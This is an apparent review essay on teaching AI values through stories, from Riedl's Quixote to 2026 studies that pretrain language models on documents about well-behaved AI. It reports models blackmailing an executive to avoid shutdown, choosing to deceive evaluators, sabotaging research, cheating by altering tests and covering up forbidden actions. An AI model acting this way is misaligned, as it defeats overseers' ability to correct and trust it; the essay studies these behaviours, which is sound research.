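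The Georgia Tech researchers picked the situations, paid the writers, asked for typical stories and rejected those that broke too many of their rules. When the host of Science Friday suggested that Riedl was putting his own moral values into the robot, Riedl replied that they were the values of "whomever we choose to tell the stories," conceding much of Moreno's point. But Riedl was right that a broad collection limits the curator's influence. Researchers who choose 60 storytellers keep some control, but less than if they wrote the rewards by hand, because no single writer determines the result.

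### What published stories leave out

Riedl himself points out that published stories skip the ordinary, and this is one of the most serious difficulties for his argument. A culture's books and movies often leave out the typical behavior that the systems search for.

He saw several ways around this. A reader can sometimes infer the norm from an exception. If a story treats a customer leaving without paying as notable, the reader can conclude that customers usually pay. Many children's books and television programs explain ordinary situations, such as a visit to the doctor or the first day of school. Researchers can also ask people to write typical stories, as his group did.

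The first of these methods requires more understanding than Scheherazade or Quixote had. Given a story about a customer who doesn't pay, Quixote would reward leaving without paying if the simulated world allowed it. Children's books avoid this problem, but they cover far fewer situations than adults encounter. Asking people for typical stories worked, but it replaced existing stories with texts that nobody would have written unprompted.

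The experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether a culture's existing stories can teach a machine that culture's values. They better support a narrower claim that Riedl made on Science Friday, that people asked for even a very simple story tend to describe the "right" way of doing things, in which characters stand in line, are polite and don't steal. This seems likely for everyday errands, because the polite way to do them is also the usual way.

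Published stories have other features that could confuse a machine, including metaphors and events told out of order. The instructions required crowd workers to write short, literal sentences, which prevented most of these problems but also made their stories less like the fiction that was supposed to hold a culture's values.

### Driving and other tasks that need more detail

Wu and Lin (2018) objected in *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents* that stories may not be detailed enough to describe sophisticated behavior such as driving a car. They proposed learning from records of what people do. The people recorded don't have to be performing the agent's task, because Wu and Lin were interested in norms that apply whatever the goal, such as helping the injured.

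Their method keeps the ordinary reward for the task and adds a correction. It estimates from the records how likely people are to take each action in a given state, and compares these probabilities with the agent's own. The agent loses points for actions it tends to take but people almost never do, and earns points for taking actions that people usually take but it tends to neglect. The correction grows with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another.

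In one test, a robot crosses a grid of 10 by 10 squares to fetch milk. There are sixteen babies on the grid, five of them crying. Entering a baby's square comforts the baby if it is crying and hurts it if it is quiet. The task reward is 20 points for reaching the milk and a loss of 1 point for any other move, regardless of what happens to the babies. The shortest route takes 18 moves, and there are 48,620 such routes, so the robot has many ways to avoid quiet babies and comfort crying ones without taking longer. With the correction, the robot hurt fewer quiet babies and comforted more crying ones, and it took about as long to learn.

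The other two tests involved driving. In one, the corrected agent hit far fewer injured cats, and in the other it picked up more elderly people stranded in traffic. The number of collisions changed little, though the agent scored slightly lower on the driving task when it also had to rescue people.

But Wu and Lin generated the human data for these tests with programs that followed ethical rules the two had written. In the milk test, the simulated people wandered at random but avoided quiet babies and comforted nearby crying ones 95% of the time. The results show that an agent can pick up a norm from behavior that follows it, but not that records of real people would contain the right norms or that designers could stop writing norms themselves.

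Wu and Lin also share Riedl's assumption that typical behavior is acceptable, and their formula strengthens it considerably. With the setting they used, the formula multiplies an action's weight by 19 for each time people chose it above the average for actions in that state, and divides it by 19 for each time below. If there are only two possible actions and three of four people choose the first, the average is two, so the weights are 19 and 1/19. The first action then gets a probability of 361/362, or about 99.7%, and an agent could lose points for choosing the second, even though one person in four chose it.

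The objection is partly right. Quixote doesn't need a story to describe every turn of the steering wheel, because the agent learns the steps between events by trial and error. But many driving norms concern those steps, such as how much distance to keep and when to slow down. If a story mentions only that Sally got into her car and arrived at the hospital, Quixote takes away a point for every action in between. The agent would learn to get there in as few actions as possible and would have no reason to drive carefully unless the simulated world made careless driving slower.

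### Knowing what to do but not why

In *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) criticized the idea that machines could learn ethics by observing behavior. They focused on inverse reinforcement learning and mentioned Riedl and Harrison only as an example of training on richer material, but some of their objections also apply to Quixote.

The first objection is that a learner copies whatever its examples do. The example is a simulated shop where an agent can buy or steal a trinket that costs 30 dollars and is worth 60 to the agent. Getting caught carries a penalty of 100. Ignoring a small time penalty, buying is worth 60 − 30 = 30, and stealing is worth 60 minus 100 times the chance of getting caught, so stealing is better if that chance is below 30%. A second agent that learned by watching the thief would also steal. Quixote has the same weakness, as the simulated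 robbery showed.

They also showed that some norms depend on what happened earlier. In their example, an agent keeps returning to a state where one of two norms applies, depending on where it came from, and the two norms require opposite actions. A policy that always chooses the same action in that state breaks a norm half the time, and no reward based only on the state and the action can fix this.

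Quixote largely avoids this problem because its state includes the agent's place in the trajectory tree. Arnold and colleagues anticipated this kind of solution, which they called "moral splitting." It treats two otherwise identical states as different if the agent's history makes a moral difference. They argued that inverse reinforcement learning alone can't determine which parts of the history matter. Quixote gets this information from the stories, which is an advantage, but only for events that the stories mention and the program can match to actions.

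The objection that applies most strongly is that a learner may know what people do in a situation but not why they do it. In an example from Arnold and colleagues, a person waiting in line who is asked what they are doing might say they are waiting for a ticket, or explain how a line works. Quixote has only a reward for waiting and a place for it in the tree.

Stories do have an advantage over observed behavior in this respect, as Riedl could reply, because they can include what a character is thinking. But his systems could not use that information. If a writer explained that John waited because the others had been there first, Quixote could only reward the waiting. The explanation matters when circumstances change. Someone who knows why people wait can walk past a line for a different counter, or leave the line to help a person who has collapsed.

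Without reasons, an agent also can't recognize that different actions serve the same purpose. Arnold and colleagues point out that a person can attend to someone in pain by calling a nurse or holding their hand. A trajectory tree can include both as acceptable branches, but it doesn't show that they serve the same purpose. If neither were possible, the agent would have no basis for finding another way to help.

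Arnold and colleagues preferred to state norms explicitly, in logical form, and have the agent seek rewards only among the actions that best comply with them. In a small gridworld with two goals, an agent with a rule against entering the nearer one learns to go to the other. Arnold and colleagues agreed with Riedl that programmers can't write every norm by hand, and suggested that machines could also learn explicit norms from instructions in ordinary language.

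Riedl's group already had something like a list of forbidden acts. He told Conn that when the researchers test their system, there are things they don't want to see it do, but they don't tell it in advance what those are. This makes the test more informative, since the agent has to avoid those acts without being told to. But a robot in a real pharmacy would be safer if the researchers also told it about the forbidden acts they can already name.

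### Extreme circumstances and press reports

In a passage quoted in the World Economic Forum's *Worried about killer robots?*, Riedl and Harrison wrote that preventing all harm to people may be impossible. They expected an encultured machine to try to avoid psychotic-appearing behavior "except under the most extreme circumstances." Those circumstances may not have to be very extreme, since in the earlier pharmacy example, theft became the better choice when the line took more than 21 steps.

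Georgia Tech's press release was worded less carefully on this point. Riedl said in it that story comprehension could "eliminate" psychotic-appearing behavior, though he also described Quixote, more cautiously, as a first step.

Some of the press coverage went further. Engadget's *AIs get a crash course in humanity by interpreting stories* (2016) opened by suggesting that thoughtful storytelling might be the key to machines that won't "go rogue and slaughter us all." The World Economic Forum reported that the researchers had shown fables and folktales can teach machines right and wrong, and gave the tortoise and the hare as an example. WABE's *Ga. Tech Scientists, Don Quixote Teach Robots Human Values* also mentioned children's stories.

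The two experiments used accounts of an errand and a bank robbery, not fables. The belief that they used fables is understandable, because Riedl often described his long-term plans alongside his current work. His position paper mentions the tale of George Washington and the cherry tree, and the press release quotes him on fables and novels.

Smaller details also changed in press coverage. The Monitor wrote that Quixote would learn to wait in line and be polite when buying milk, but Pharmacy World had no event for waiting in line. Discover reported that Riedl had crowdsourced stories about going to the pharmacy as an initial experiment. Li did collect such stories, but the published Pharmacy World experiment didn't use them. Vice more accurately reported that the errand was simulated and the stories had been written for the experiment.

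Riedl's own descriptions were often plainer than the headlines. In Science Friday's *How Do You Teach a Robot Right From Wrong?*, an article based on the radio interview, he said the work was "still at a simpler stage" and that it was hard for a program to figure out a story's morals. When asked on the air what the stories were like, he gave two example sentences: John walks to the bank, and John stands in line waiting for the teller.

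## Training language models on stories and documents about well-behaved AI

Riedl wanted a machine to learn from everything a culture has written, and pretraining a language model comes close to that. The training text includes many stories in which AI turns on people. In 2025 and 2026, several groups tested whether such text makes a model behave worse as an assistant, and whether adding stories or other documents about well-behaved AI makes it behave better.

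When a text introduces an AI assistant, a base model continues it with the behavior it has learned to associate with AI assistants. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) use the term alignment prior for the mix of good and bad behavior that a base model draws on when it plays a particular character. If most of the AIs in the training text lie or resist being shut down, the model may make an assistant do the same, which the paper calls self-fulfilling misalignment. Later training then has to overcome that tendency.

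Developers can try to change the prior with synthetic document fine-tuning. They have a language model write many texts that resemble ordinary training data, such as news reports, textbook chapters or stories, and then train a model further on them. Only some of these texts are exemplar stories, in which a character behaves as the learner should, so good results with synthetic documents do not necessarily show that exemplar stories work.

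### Adding good and bad examples to the training text

Tice and several of his coauthors work at Geodesic Research in Cambridge, England. The team compared four versions of a language model with 6.9 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Each version learned from about 500 billion tokens of web text and then from another 50 billion tokens in midtraining, a final stage of base-model training that uses higher-quality text. The versions differed mainly in their training text about AI.

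One version learned from the unfiltered text. For another, the researchers removed discussion of AI and of sinister nonhuman minds, such as HAL 9000 in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, using a list of terms that flagged 9.3% of the pretraining text. The other two learned from the unfiltered text plus about 1% synthetic documents, which showed AIs behaving badly for one version and well for the other.

The test has 4,174 questions. Each describes a situation and offers the model two actions. One of them is harmful but, like avoiding shutdown or gaining resources, would be useful for almost any goal. In one example, the model is designing its successor. It can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals, or make it loyal to the model's own values and hide this from the people who evaluate it. The misalignment rate is the share of questions on which the model chooses the harmful action.

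Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from existing texts about AI safety, basing 2,671 on articles, essays and podcasts and 1,503 on a textbook. The synthetic documents cover only the situations in the first group, so the textbook questions test whether the effect extends to situations the documents don't cover.

| Base model | Misalignment rate, article questions | Misalignment rate, textbook questions |
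|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered text | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

Good examples had by far the largest effect, though filtering also helped. Tice and colleagues point out that in many of the good documents the AI considers the harmful action and then rejects it, while the filtered model had been trained on almost no text about AIs facing such decisions.

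The rates for the other models are harder to interpret. The researchers asked every question with the two answers in both orders, so a model that guessed, or always picked the first answer, would score 50%. The unfiltered model scored 45%, which is close to that, so it had no strong preference for the good action, but it wasn't strongly inclined to misbehave either. The bad examples raised the rate by 6 points on the article questions and not at all on the textbook questions.

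All four models then received the same further training, on 2.15 million example conversations followed by 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. Afterward, when instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the unfiltered model still chose the harmful action on 34% of the article questions, compared with 9% for the model trained on good examples. The benefit lasted, but this training was much simpler than what leading companies do and included no reinforcement learning on tasks such as math or coding.

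The model trained on examples of badly behaved AI ended up with a lower misalignment rate than the model trained on unfiltered data. If models just behaved like the AIs in their training data, it should have had the highest rate of the four. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behavior may be easier to train out of a model that has learned to represent it clearly.

The good examples made the models slightly less capable. The average score on seven standard tests fell from 0.49 to 0.45 when the researchers added the documents throughout training, and to 0.47 when they added them only near the end.

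### How close the documents were to the test

The researchers generated the documents from the article questions, with about 2,800 good documents for each. A model could therefore do well on those questions by remembering what the AI in the documents did. Simple recall of this kind can't explain the textbook results, where the rate fell from 40% to 6% on questions that had no documents of their own.

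But the same model wrote both groups of questions, in the same two-choice format, and both deal with risks that AI safety researchers often discuss, such as deception and power seeking. The results on the textbook questions show that the trained model learned more than a set of answers, but they don't show how it would behave in a long conversation or while carrying out a task on a computer.

A separate personality test also suggests that the effect is fairly narrow. The good examples lowered the model's scores for manipulativeness and psychopathy, but barely changed broad traits of ordinary personality, such as agreeableness and conscientiousness.

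In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested the same kind of documents on a larger model and in more realistic situations. Korbak and his coauthors started with a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. They trained one copy on 230,000 documents (about 340 million tokens) about well-behaved AIs and another on the same amount about badly behaved AIs, and gave a third neither set. They then trained all three copies to reason about math, coding and other questions, partly through reinforcement learning, but gave them no safety training that could have hidden the documents' effect.

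On Tice's questions, the three models came out in the expected order, with smaller differences than in the original study. The order did not hold on tests less similar to those questions. The model trained on good documents and the one trained on bad documents scored about the same on five of seven chat tests. The first did better on a test of blackmail, and the second did better on a test of concern for people's long-term well-being. Both scored at least as high as the model trained on neither set. In tests where the models acted as agents, such as impossible coding tasks that gave them a reason to cheat, the three did not differ significantly on average.

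If bad examples help about as much as good ones, the model probably isn't imitating the AIs in the documents, at least in the chat tests. OpenAI suggests that both sets made AI misbehavior more prominent to the model, which may have helped it learn good behavior in later training. The experiment doesn't rule out a larger effect from adding more documents or adding them earlier. But Tice and his coauthors got good results on their own questions with about 500 million tokens of synthetic text added near the end of training, so the number of tokens is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

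Researchers disagree about how much the timing matters. In the Geodesic study, adding documents about well-behaved AI throughout training gave a misalignment rate of 13.2% after the later training stages, compared with 15.2% when they were added only in the last 1% of base-model training. If adding them late works nearly as well, developers could improve an existing base model without starting over.

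*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger difference using comments instead of stories. A language model inserted short first-person comments into about 10% of the pretraining documents, each judging the document's content by a written set of norms. One model with 3 billion parameters was trained on these comments from the beginning, and another was trained on the same comments only in the final stage. In moral dilemmas that the training had not targeted, the first model chose the risky option less often, while the second did no better than a model trained without comments. The first model's advantage over the second was 19 percentage points, compared with about 4 in a smaller pair of models.

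The two studies may have found different results because they tested different things. Tice's documents describe an AI making the kind of decision the model is tested on, and a model may be able to learn that late in training. Minder's comments respond to whatever the document contains, so the model has to apply the underlying norms to an unfamiliar dilemma. On a more familiar task, refusing harmful requests disguised to get past the model's training, late comments worked at least as well as early ones.

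### Novels with a helpful AI companion

Most of Tice's documents imitated nonfiction, such as research papers, news articles and lecture transcripts, though some were science fiction passages or movie plot summaries. The researchers tested fiction separately, using two collections from Hyperstition AI, a project run by Aaron Silverbook. Hyperstition is the idea that writing about something can help bring it into existence.

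Aaron Silverbook's *Silicon Morality Plays* describes the first collection as 5,000 AI-written novels that retell well-known plots. In the new *Huckleberry Finn*, for example, Huck has a helpful AI companion who doesn't later turn evil. Silverbook borrowed the plots because language models were bad at deciding when a story should end. The plots for about 2,000 of the novels came from chatbot summaries of popular out-of-copyright books, and the rest came from a collection of online summaries. Each novel also got three randomly chosen storytelling conventions for variety.

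The second collection is about an invented kind of angel that loves humanity and sticks to a written set of principles even under pressure. The word "AI" already has a bad reputation in the training text, so the researchers named this being with a token the model had never seen. After training, they could tell the model that it was one of these beings and see whether it behaved like the ones in the stories. Silverbook wrote beforehand that he didn't really expect this to work, but that it took few enough resources to be worth trying.

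Tice and colleagues trained models on each collection during midtraining, where the added text made up 1% to 2% of the total, and compared them with a model trained on the usual good documents. They used 5,219 of the retold novels (about 881 million tokens) and 28,872 stories about the invented being (about 346 million tokens). Both collections lowered the misalignment rate much less than the documents did, which they reported as a negative result for stories.

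The stories about the invented being may have had some effect. When told that it was one of these beings, the model chose the harmful action less often than the unfiltered model. But the researchers had also filtered AI discussion out of its training text, and filtering alone had lowered the rate of harmful choices from 45% to 31% in the main experiment. So the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the stories.

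One explanation for the weak results is that most of the words in a story describe plot, scenery and other people. The average retold novel has about 169,000 tokens, while the average synthetic document has about 740. A developer could fit roughly 230 of these documents into the length of one novel, and each states directly what an AI did in a difficult situation and why. The good character in the stories was also often not the main character.

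The documents also cover the high-stakes decisions in the test, which the stories mostly do not. A model with 6.9 billion parameters may be too small to learn from a story about a loyal companion in a historical adventure that it shouldn't deceive its developers about its successor. Because form and subject changed together, the experiment only tentatively suggests that dense, repetitive statements work better than long fiction. A fairer test would turn the same scenarios into both stories and short reports, and Tice and colleagues propose something similar for the invented being.

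### Stories that show how an AI thinks

Anthropic got better results with shorter stories about AIs that follow the company's principles. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) wanted to explain why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes misbehaved in fictional dilemmas. In the best-known dilemma, a model with access to a company's email learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Some models threatened to expose the affair.

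Nearly all of the safety training for Claude 4 consisted of ordinary chats in which the model had no tools. Kutasov and colleagues think that in the unfamiliar role of an agent, the model fell back on its alignment prior, treating the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continuing it as such stories usually continue. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This fits the explanation, because the safety training had been about a character called Claude.

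To improve the prior, the researchers had a base model write stories. They began the prompt with Anthropic's constitution, a document about how Claude should think and behave. They then added a statement that Claude had studied the constitution and written stories about superintelligent AI, followed by a title. The base model continued the text with a story in which the AI followed the constitution.

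The researchers trained another base model on 14 million tokens of these stories and then on ordinary chats, and trained a comparison model only on the chats. The stories significantly reduced the misalignment rate in the dilemmas, even though they were clearly fictional and the researchers had not requested stories about blackmail or similar temptations. This is the study's most direct evidence that stories alone can help.

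For a later experiment, the researchers generated about 12,000 stories, or roughly 30 million tokens, in which an AI sets healthy boundaries, deals with self-criticism or stays calm in a difficult conversation, often with a user. The narrator describes the AI's thoughts and feelings throughout. Adding these stories to a collection of other documents reduced blackmail and other misbehavior by a factor of between 1.3 and 3. A model that had misbehaved in 30% of cases, for example, would then do so in 10% to 23%.

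Kutasov and colleagues argue that narration can show the reasons for an action as well as the action. Riedl had made the same case for stories, although Quixote could reward only the action. An experiment in *Story Imprinting* (2026) shows that language models can pick up an attitude from narration alone. In the generated stories, a person helps a colleague with a spreadsheet or comforts someone in trouble. The dialogue is always helpful, and only body language and imagery suggest which kind of task the helper enjoys. In one story, a helper's fingers pause "as though the mention of ranges had turned the air viscous."

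After training on 4,000 such stories, the model Kimi-K2.6 had to choose between a spreadsheet task and an emotional support task. It chose the spreadsheet 66% of the time if the helpers in the stories had seemed to enjoy spreadsheets, 16% if they had seemed to dislike them, and 43% if the narration was neutral. The researchers had removed any story that stated a preference outright, so the model had to infer it. The result makes it more plausible that the narrated thoughts in Anthropic's stories mattered, though choosing between two tasks is very different from deciding whether to blackmail someone.

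Anthropic's largest reduction in the blackmail rate, from 65% to 19%, came from combining a large collection of documents about the constitution with an emphasis on positive stories. We can't tell from these two rates how much the stories contributed. The documents imitated blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts, or discussed the constitution as a student might in a report. The blackmail rate kept falling as the collection grew to about 350 million tokens.

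Kutasov and colleagues are unsure why the stories work. They believe the psychological content matters, but think it possible that any stories about kind and ethical AIs would work. The retold novels are some evidence that kind AI characters aren't enough, since their AI companions were also kind and helpful and the novels did little to improve Tice's model. However, the two studies used different models, tests and story lengths. A better test of whether the psychological content matters would be to remove the inner monologue from Anthropic's stories and keep the plots, much as the spreadsheet study kept the dialogue and changed the narration.

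### Why good examples in chat were not enough

Anthropic also tried the obvious alternative of showing the model how to behave in situations like the test. The researchers generated scenarios in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, and kept about 10,000 responses in which the AI didn't use the unethical way. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on these responses lowered its average misalignment rate in three dilemmas only from 22% to 15%.

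They then generated new responses with an extra instruction, for example to think carefully about the AI's role and to be open about uncertainty. They removed the instruction before training, so the model saw only the resulting responses. The AI in these responses again did the right thing every time, but it now tended to discuss its values and obligations. Training on responses generated with the best version of the instruction lowered the rate to about 3%.

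In both sets the AI refused to misbehave, and a comparison with equal numbers of responses gave similar results, so neither refusal nor the size of the sets explains the difference. It must come from something else in the responses, most likely the ethical reasoning. The instruction could also have changed other things, such as how readily the AI left decisions to people.

In a third set of chats, the user faces the dilemma instead of the AI, such as whether to let automated defenses for a power grid act without human approval, and the AI gives careful advice. Training on three million tokens of this advice reduced the rate to about 1%, as did training on 85 million tokens of responses to scenarios like the test. Before training, Claude had rewritten each piece of advice to fit the constitution better. Without this rewriting, the rate was 19%, so the subject of the conversations had little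 effect unless the answers were very good.

Training on the advice also improved the model's behavior in a broader automated audit more than training on scenarios like the test did. Anthropic had used such scenarios to train Claude Sonnet 4.5. That model almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was trained with the newer methods. A low blackmail rate can therefore be misleading if the training resembled the test. This objection applies less to the positive stories than to Tice's documents, because the stories weren't generated from the test scenarios.

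Stories and advice both let the model read an explanation of good behavior, but advice is written as the assistant's own words in a conversation, while a story or document describes the character from outside. Kutasov and colleagues found that documents taught the content of the constitution better than the same information rewritten as questions and answers. They suggest that a model is used to learning facts from documents, and that question-and-answer training might teach it that the assistant makes things up on that subject. The advantage was clear in tests of factual recall but smaller in open-ended questions about values.

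A model can know the constitution without adopting it. Models that remembered it better also blackmailed less, which suggests they had done more than memorize the text. But the models still gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, and this gap remained in Claude Opus 4.5.

Finally, the researchers tested whether the improvement would survive reinforcement learning. They prepared four versions of a smaller Claude model, three of which had been trained on documents about the constitution. All four then went through reinforcement learning in environments meant to make them less harmful. The three versions trained on the documents started out better and kept their advantage. None of the four had been trained on stories alone, so this is evidence about documents, or at most about documents that included some stories. The reinforcement learning also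 rewarded harmless behavior, which is an easier test than rewards that encourage cheating. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't expect their methods to prevent a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward it.

### Whether stories about evil AI are to blame

When Anthropic publicized this work, it said it believed the original source of the blackmail was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation." A forum post, *Anthropic's focus on hyperstition*, objects that the research doesn't show this. The post accepts that models learn to play characters from their training text, but finds no evidence that these portrayals of AI caused the blackmail.

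The post and the discussion below it offer other explanations. The model may have learned from stories about people, such as an employee who blackmails a boss to avoid being fired. The scenario itself may have suggested blackmail, because a reader who learns about both the affair and the shutdown expects them to be connected. Or reinforcement learning may have given the model a weak tendency to seek power. In each case, training on thousands of stories about good AIs could have suppressed the behavior without removing its cause.

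Other participants defended Anthropic. One argued that the effect of positive stories at least shows that the alignment prior influences the model's behavior after ordinary chat training, which makes bad stories a plausible cause. This is reasonable, but positive stories could improve behavior whatever caused the problem. Similarly, the experiment with different names suggests that the model expects worse behavior from AIs other than Claude, but doesn't show where it learned to expect that.

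Tice's filtered model is better evidence, because the researchers removed text about AI and the misalignment rate fell. But the filter removed far more than fiction, including news, technical discussion and safety research, so the result can't be attributed to stories. Adding bad examples tests the claim more directly, but the effect was small, absent on the textbook questions and reversed after further training. The evidence that good examples help is considerably stronger than the evidence that bad ones do harm.

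Stories about people can affect an assistant. In another *Story Imprinting* experiment, researchers trained GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 stories in which one person asks another for advice. In 100 of them, or 1.7%, the person asking becomes insulting, and the helper stays friendly but starts giving subtly harmful advice. Afterward, the model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with users who became rude and in none with users who stayed polite. A model trained only on the harmless stories gave harmful advice in 0.9% of conversations with rude users.

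No character in these stories is an AI. A helpful person who secretly turns on someone after an insult is also similar to an employee who turns on a boss after a threat, so the result makes that explanation of the blackmail more credible. The result doesn't confirm the explanation, because the researchers trained the model on thousands of very similar stories, mostly as its own replies to requests for a story. In pretraining, such stories are scattered through an enormous amount of other text.

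A model tends to imitate some characters more than others, partly depending on how much they resemble the assistant. In one comparison, half of the stories had a polite, helpful character who started talking about bees when told not to do something. The other half had a dismissive character who talked about crows. After training, the assistant showed the helpful character's habit in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive character's in about 10%. When the researchers instructed the model to be dismissive, the pattern reversed. The model had learned both habits and used the one that matched the character it was playing.

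This gives some support to both sides. A fictional computer that despises people is very unlike a polite assistant, so stories about it may have little effect on how the assistant ordinarily behaves. But the model has learned how that character behaves, and a prompt that reads like the opening of a thriller could lead the model to behave the same way. A helpful character who does something terrible may be a worse influence than an obvious villain, because it is more like the assistant.

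Another worry in the forum post is that blaming bad stories pressures people to stop writing about the dangers of AI. A company that trains a model on such text is responsible for the result, not the novelists and researchers who wrote the text. The post also argues that a very capable AI with harmful goals would recognize the value of power without reading about it. The experiments described here can't settle that question, since they involve models choosing between two printed answers or acting in short fictional scenarios.

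### Where the training fails to generalize

Training on documents seems unable to prevent some kinds of misbehavior. Models trained with rewards can learn to cheat, for instance by altering the tests that check their code. A model that learns to cheat this way sometimes starts misbehaving in unrelated situations too, which researchers call emergent misalignment. One possible reason is that the model comes to see itself as the kind of character that breaks rules.

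If so, it might help to teach the model beforehand that this kind of cheating is acceptable. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested this by training a 70-billion-parameter model on about 56,000 synthetic documents mixed with an equal amount of ordinary text. The documents presented cheating as a useful way for developers to find and fix flaws in their training environments, but they did not protect the model from emergent misalignment. Tice and his coauthors also found no such protection from their good examples. Telling a model in its instructions during training that cheating is allowed does work fairly well, so the idea may be sound even though documents are a poor way to convey it.

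Anthropic's own researchers have also become more cautious in public. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. His team, which studies what happens inside models, now puts more effort into finding the causes of misbehavior. He mentions cases where Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions.

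Lindsey was writing about alignment training in general, not stories in particular. But by May 2026, Anthropic had applied the methods in *Teaching Claude Why* to every Claude model it had released since Opus 4.5, and had reported that Opus 4.5 never misbehaved in the blackmail test or the related dilemmas. The later attacks took place during cybersecurity exercises, where a model has a technical task, real tools and a reason to break into something. Training on stories about calm, considerate AIs in difficult conversations may not do much to prepare a model for that situation.

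## Which assumptions carried over to language models

Quixote predates the current work on language models by about ten years. During that time, Riedl, Harrison and researchers who drew on their work replaced most of Quixote's parts, usually with language models.

### What replaced the parts of Quixote

Quixote's crowdsourced stories cost money and contained nothing to show that theft is wrong. For *Learning Norms from Stories*, Riedl, Harrison and two colleagues used a children's comic instead. They took 1,387 sentences from *Goofus & Gallant* strips published between 1995 and 2017, and labeled each sentence good or bad depending on which boy was acting. They replaced the boys' names with pronouns so a program couldn't look for "Goofus," and trained several classifiers on half of the sentences. The best one, based on the language model BERT, labeled 91% of the other half correctly, compared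 with 82% for twenty people who tried the same task.

The classifier replaced the plot graph and the trajectory tree as the representation of acceptable behavior. Unlike Quixote, it could recognize a bad action. But it classified each sentence separately, so it could not detect whether a customer had waited in line before paying.

The same group later used such a classifier to adjust an agent's rewards. Ammanabrolu, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives*, applied norms earlier, before the agent learns its policy. Their agent plays text adventure games, in which it reads descriptions and types commands. A game of average difficulty allows around 100 trillion commands at each step, so a small language model first suggests a short list of sensible ones. To keep harmful actions off this list, the researchers used Delphi to judge which actions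 were harmful. Delphi is a model with 11 billion parameters that had learned from 1.7 million moral judgments about everyday situations.

Delphi was too large to consult at every step, so they used it only to weight the small model's training examples:

weight = 1 − P(bad)

P(bad) is Delphi's estimate of the probability that an action is bad in its context. An action with a 90% probability of being bad counts a tenth as much as one that is certainly harmless, so the small model learns to suggest it less often.

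The resulting agent did 25% less harm than the next best agent, relative to its progress in the games. Its total harm was about 15% lower. When the researchers also subtracted points for harmful actions, as a Quixote-style reward might, the agent did more harm and its average score fell from 3.8% to 2.5% of the maximum. These scores are very low, so the results mostly concern the opening stages of the games.

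Story Shaping, a 2023 method that rewards an agent for making its world resemble a story's, then removed the need for a crowd of storytellers. It needs only one story, and Peng and colleagues found that ChatGPT could write it. They first tested stories written by people. In a game about getting ready for work, the story-trained agent took about 16 steps and an ordinary agent took 7, partly because the story-trained agent stopped for things like breakfast. Of the people who compared the two, 64% thought the story-trained agent showed more common sense and 9% preferred the ordinary one. With a story by ChatGPT, the split was 71% to 14%. Each comparison had only about ten participants, but the ChatGPT story did no worse than the human-written one.

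Harrison, by then at the University of Kentucky, gave a talk in 2024 about using GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, for value alignment. The slides, *Practical Value Alignment Using GPT-4o (and T5)*, use the example of a machine that has to fetch groceries, which is similar to the pharmacy errand. They then cite "black and white morality" as a problem with the comic. A classifier trained on the comic can label an action as bad without identifying the principle the action violates.

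*The Goofus & Gallant Story Corpus for Practical Value Alignment* (Nahian, Tasrin and colleagues, 2025) describes the same approach in detail. Crowd workers first tried to choose the relevant principles from a list of 27, but their agreement was only moderate. The researchers then gave this moral labeling, too, to a language model, GPT-4o. In a check of 100 examples, reviewers accepted at least one of its two suggestions 93% of the time and both 61% of the time. The reviewers had an easier task than the crowd workers, since they only had to approve or reject GPT-4o's choices.

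### Whether the newer work descends from the older

Later papers from this period refer back to earlier ones. *Learning Norms from Stories* cites Quixote and presents its classifier as a complement to it. Ammanabrolu and colleagues cite the work that used the comic, and Peng and colleagues contrast their method with Quixote.

The recent work on language models doesn't visibly build on Riedl and Harrison's work at Georgia Tech. Tice and colleagues cite nothing by either of them. They write that their paper would not exist without essays by Alex Turner, Joe Carlsmith and two pseudonymous writers, nostalgebraist and Janus. Kutasov and colleagues don't mention the Georgia Tech work in the body of their post either.

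Missing citations are imperfect evidence that Quixote had no influence. Nahian and colleagues don't cite the 2016 Quixote papers, even though Riedl and Harrison are among the coauthors. But nothing suggests that the newer groups got the idea from Georgia Tech, and people have taught children with stories for so long that researchers could easily have arrived at it independently. The similarities discussed below are therefore between ideas, and it would be wrong to call the newer methods descendants of Quixote.

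### Existing fiction as a source and a hazard

Riedl assumed that a culture's stories hold its values, though the Quixote experiments used only stories written for the purpose. Pretraining uses a culture's existing stories, along with most other available text, and this seems to teach a model a lot about norms. In the 2019 experiments, BERT reached 91% after training on only about 700 labeled sentences from the comic, while a simpler network without BERT's pretraining reached 75% after training on the same sentences. Some of the difference may come from a better grasp of English, but pretraining had probably also taught BERT a lot about which behavior people consider rude.

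The same text contains stories about murderous computers. Kutasov and colleagues think Claude most likely learned its expectations about other AIs from science fiction, and they generated new stories to counteract them. The evidence that fiction caused Claude's misbehavior is weak, but a leading developer has already changed how it trains its models because of this suspicion. In 2016, Riedl worried that published stories would be hard for a machine to learn from because they skip the ordinary, and was much less worried that a machine would learn the wrong lesson from them.

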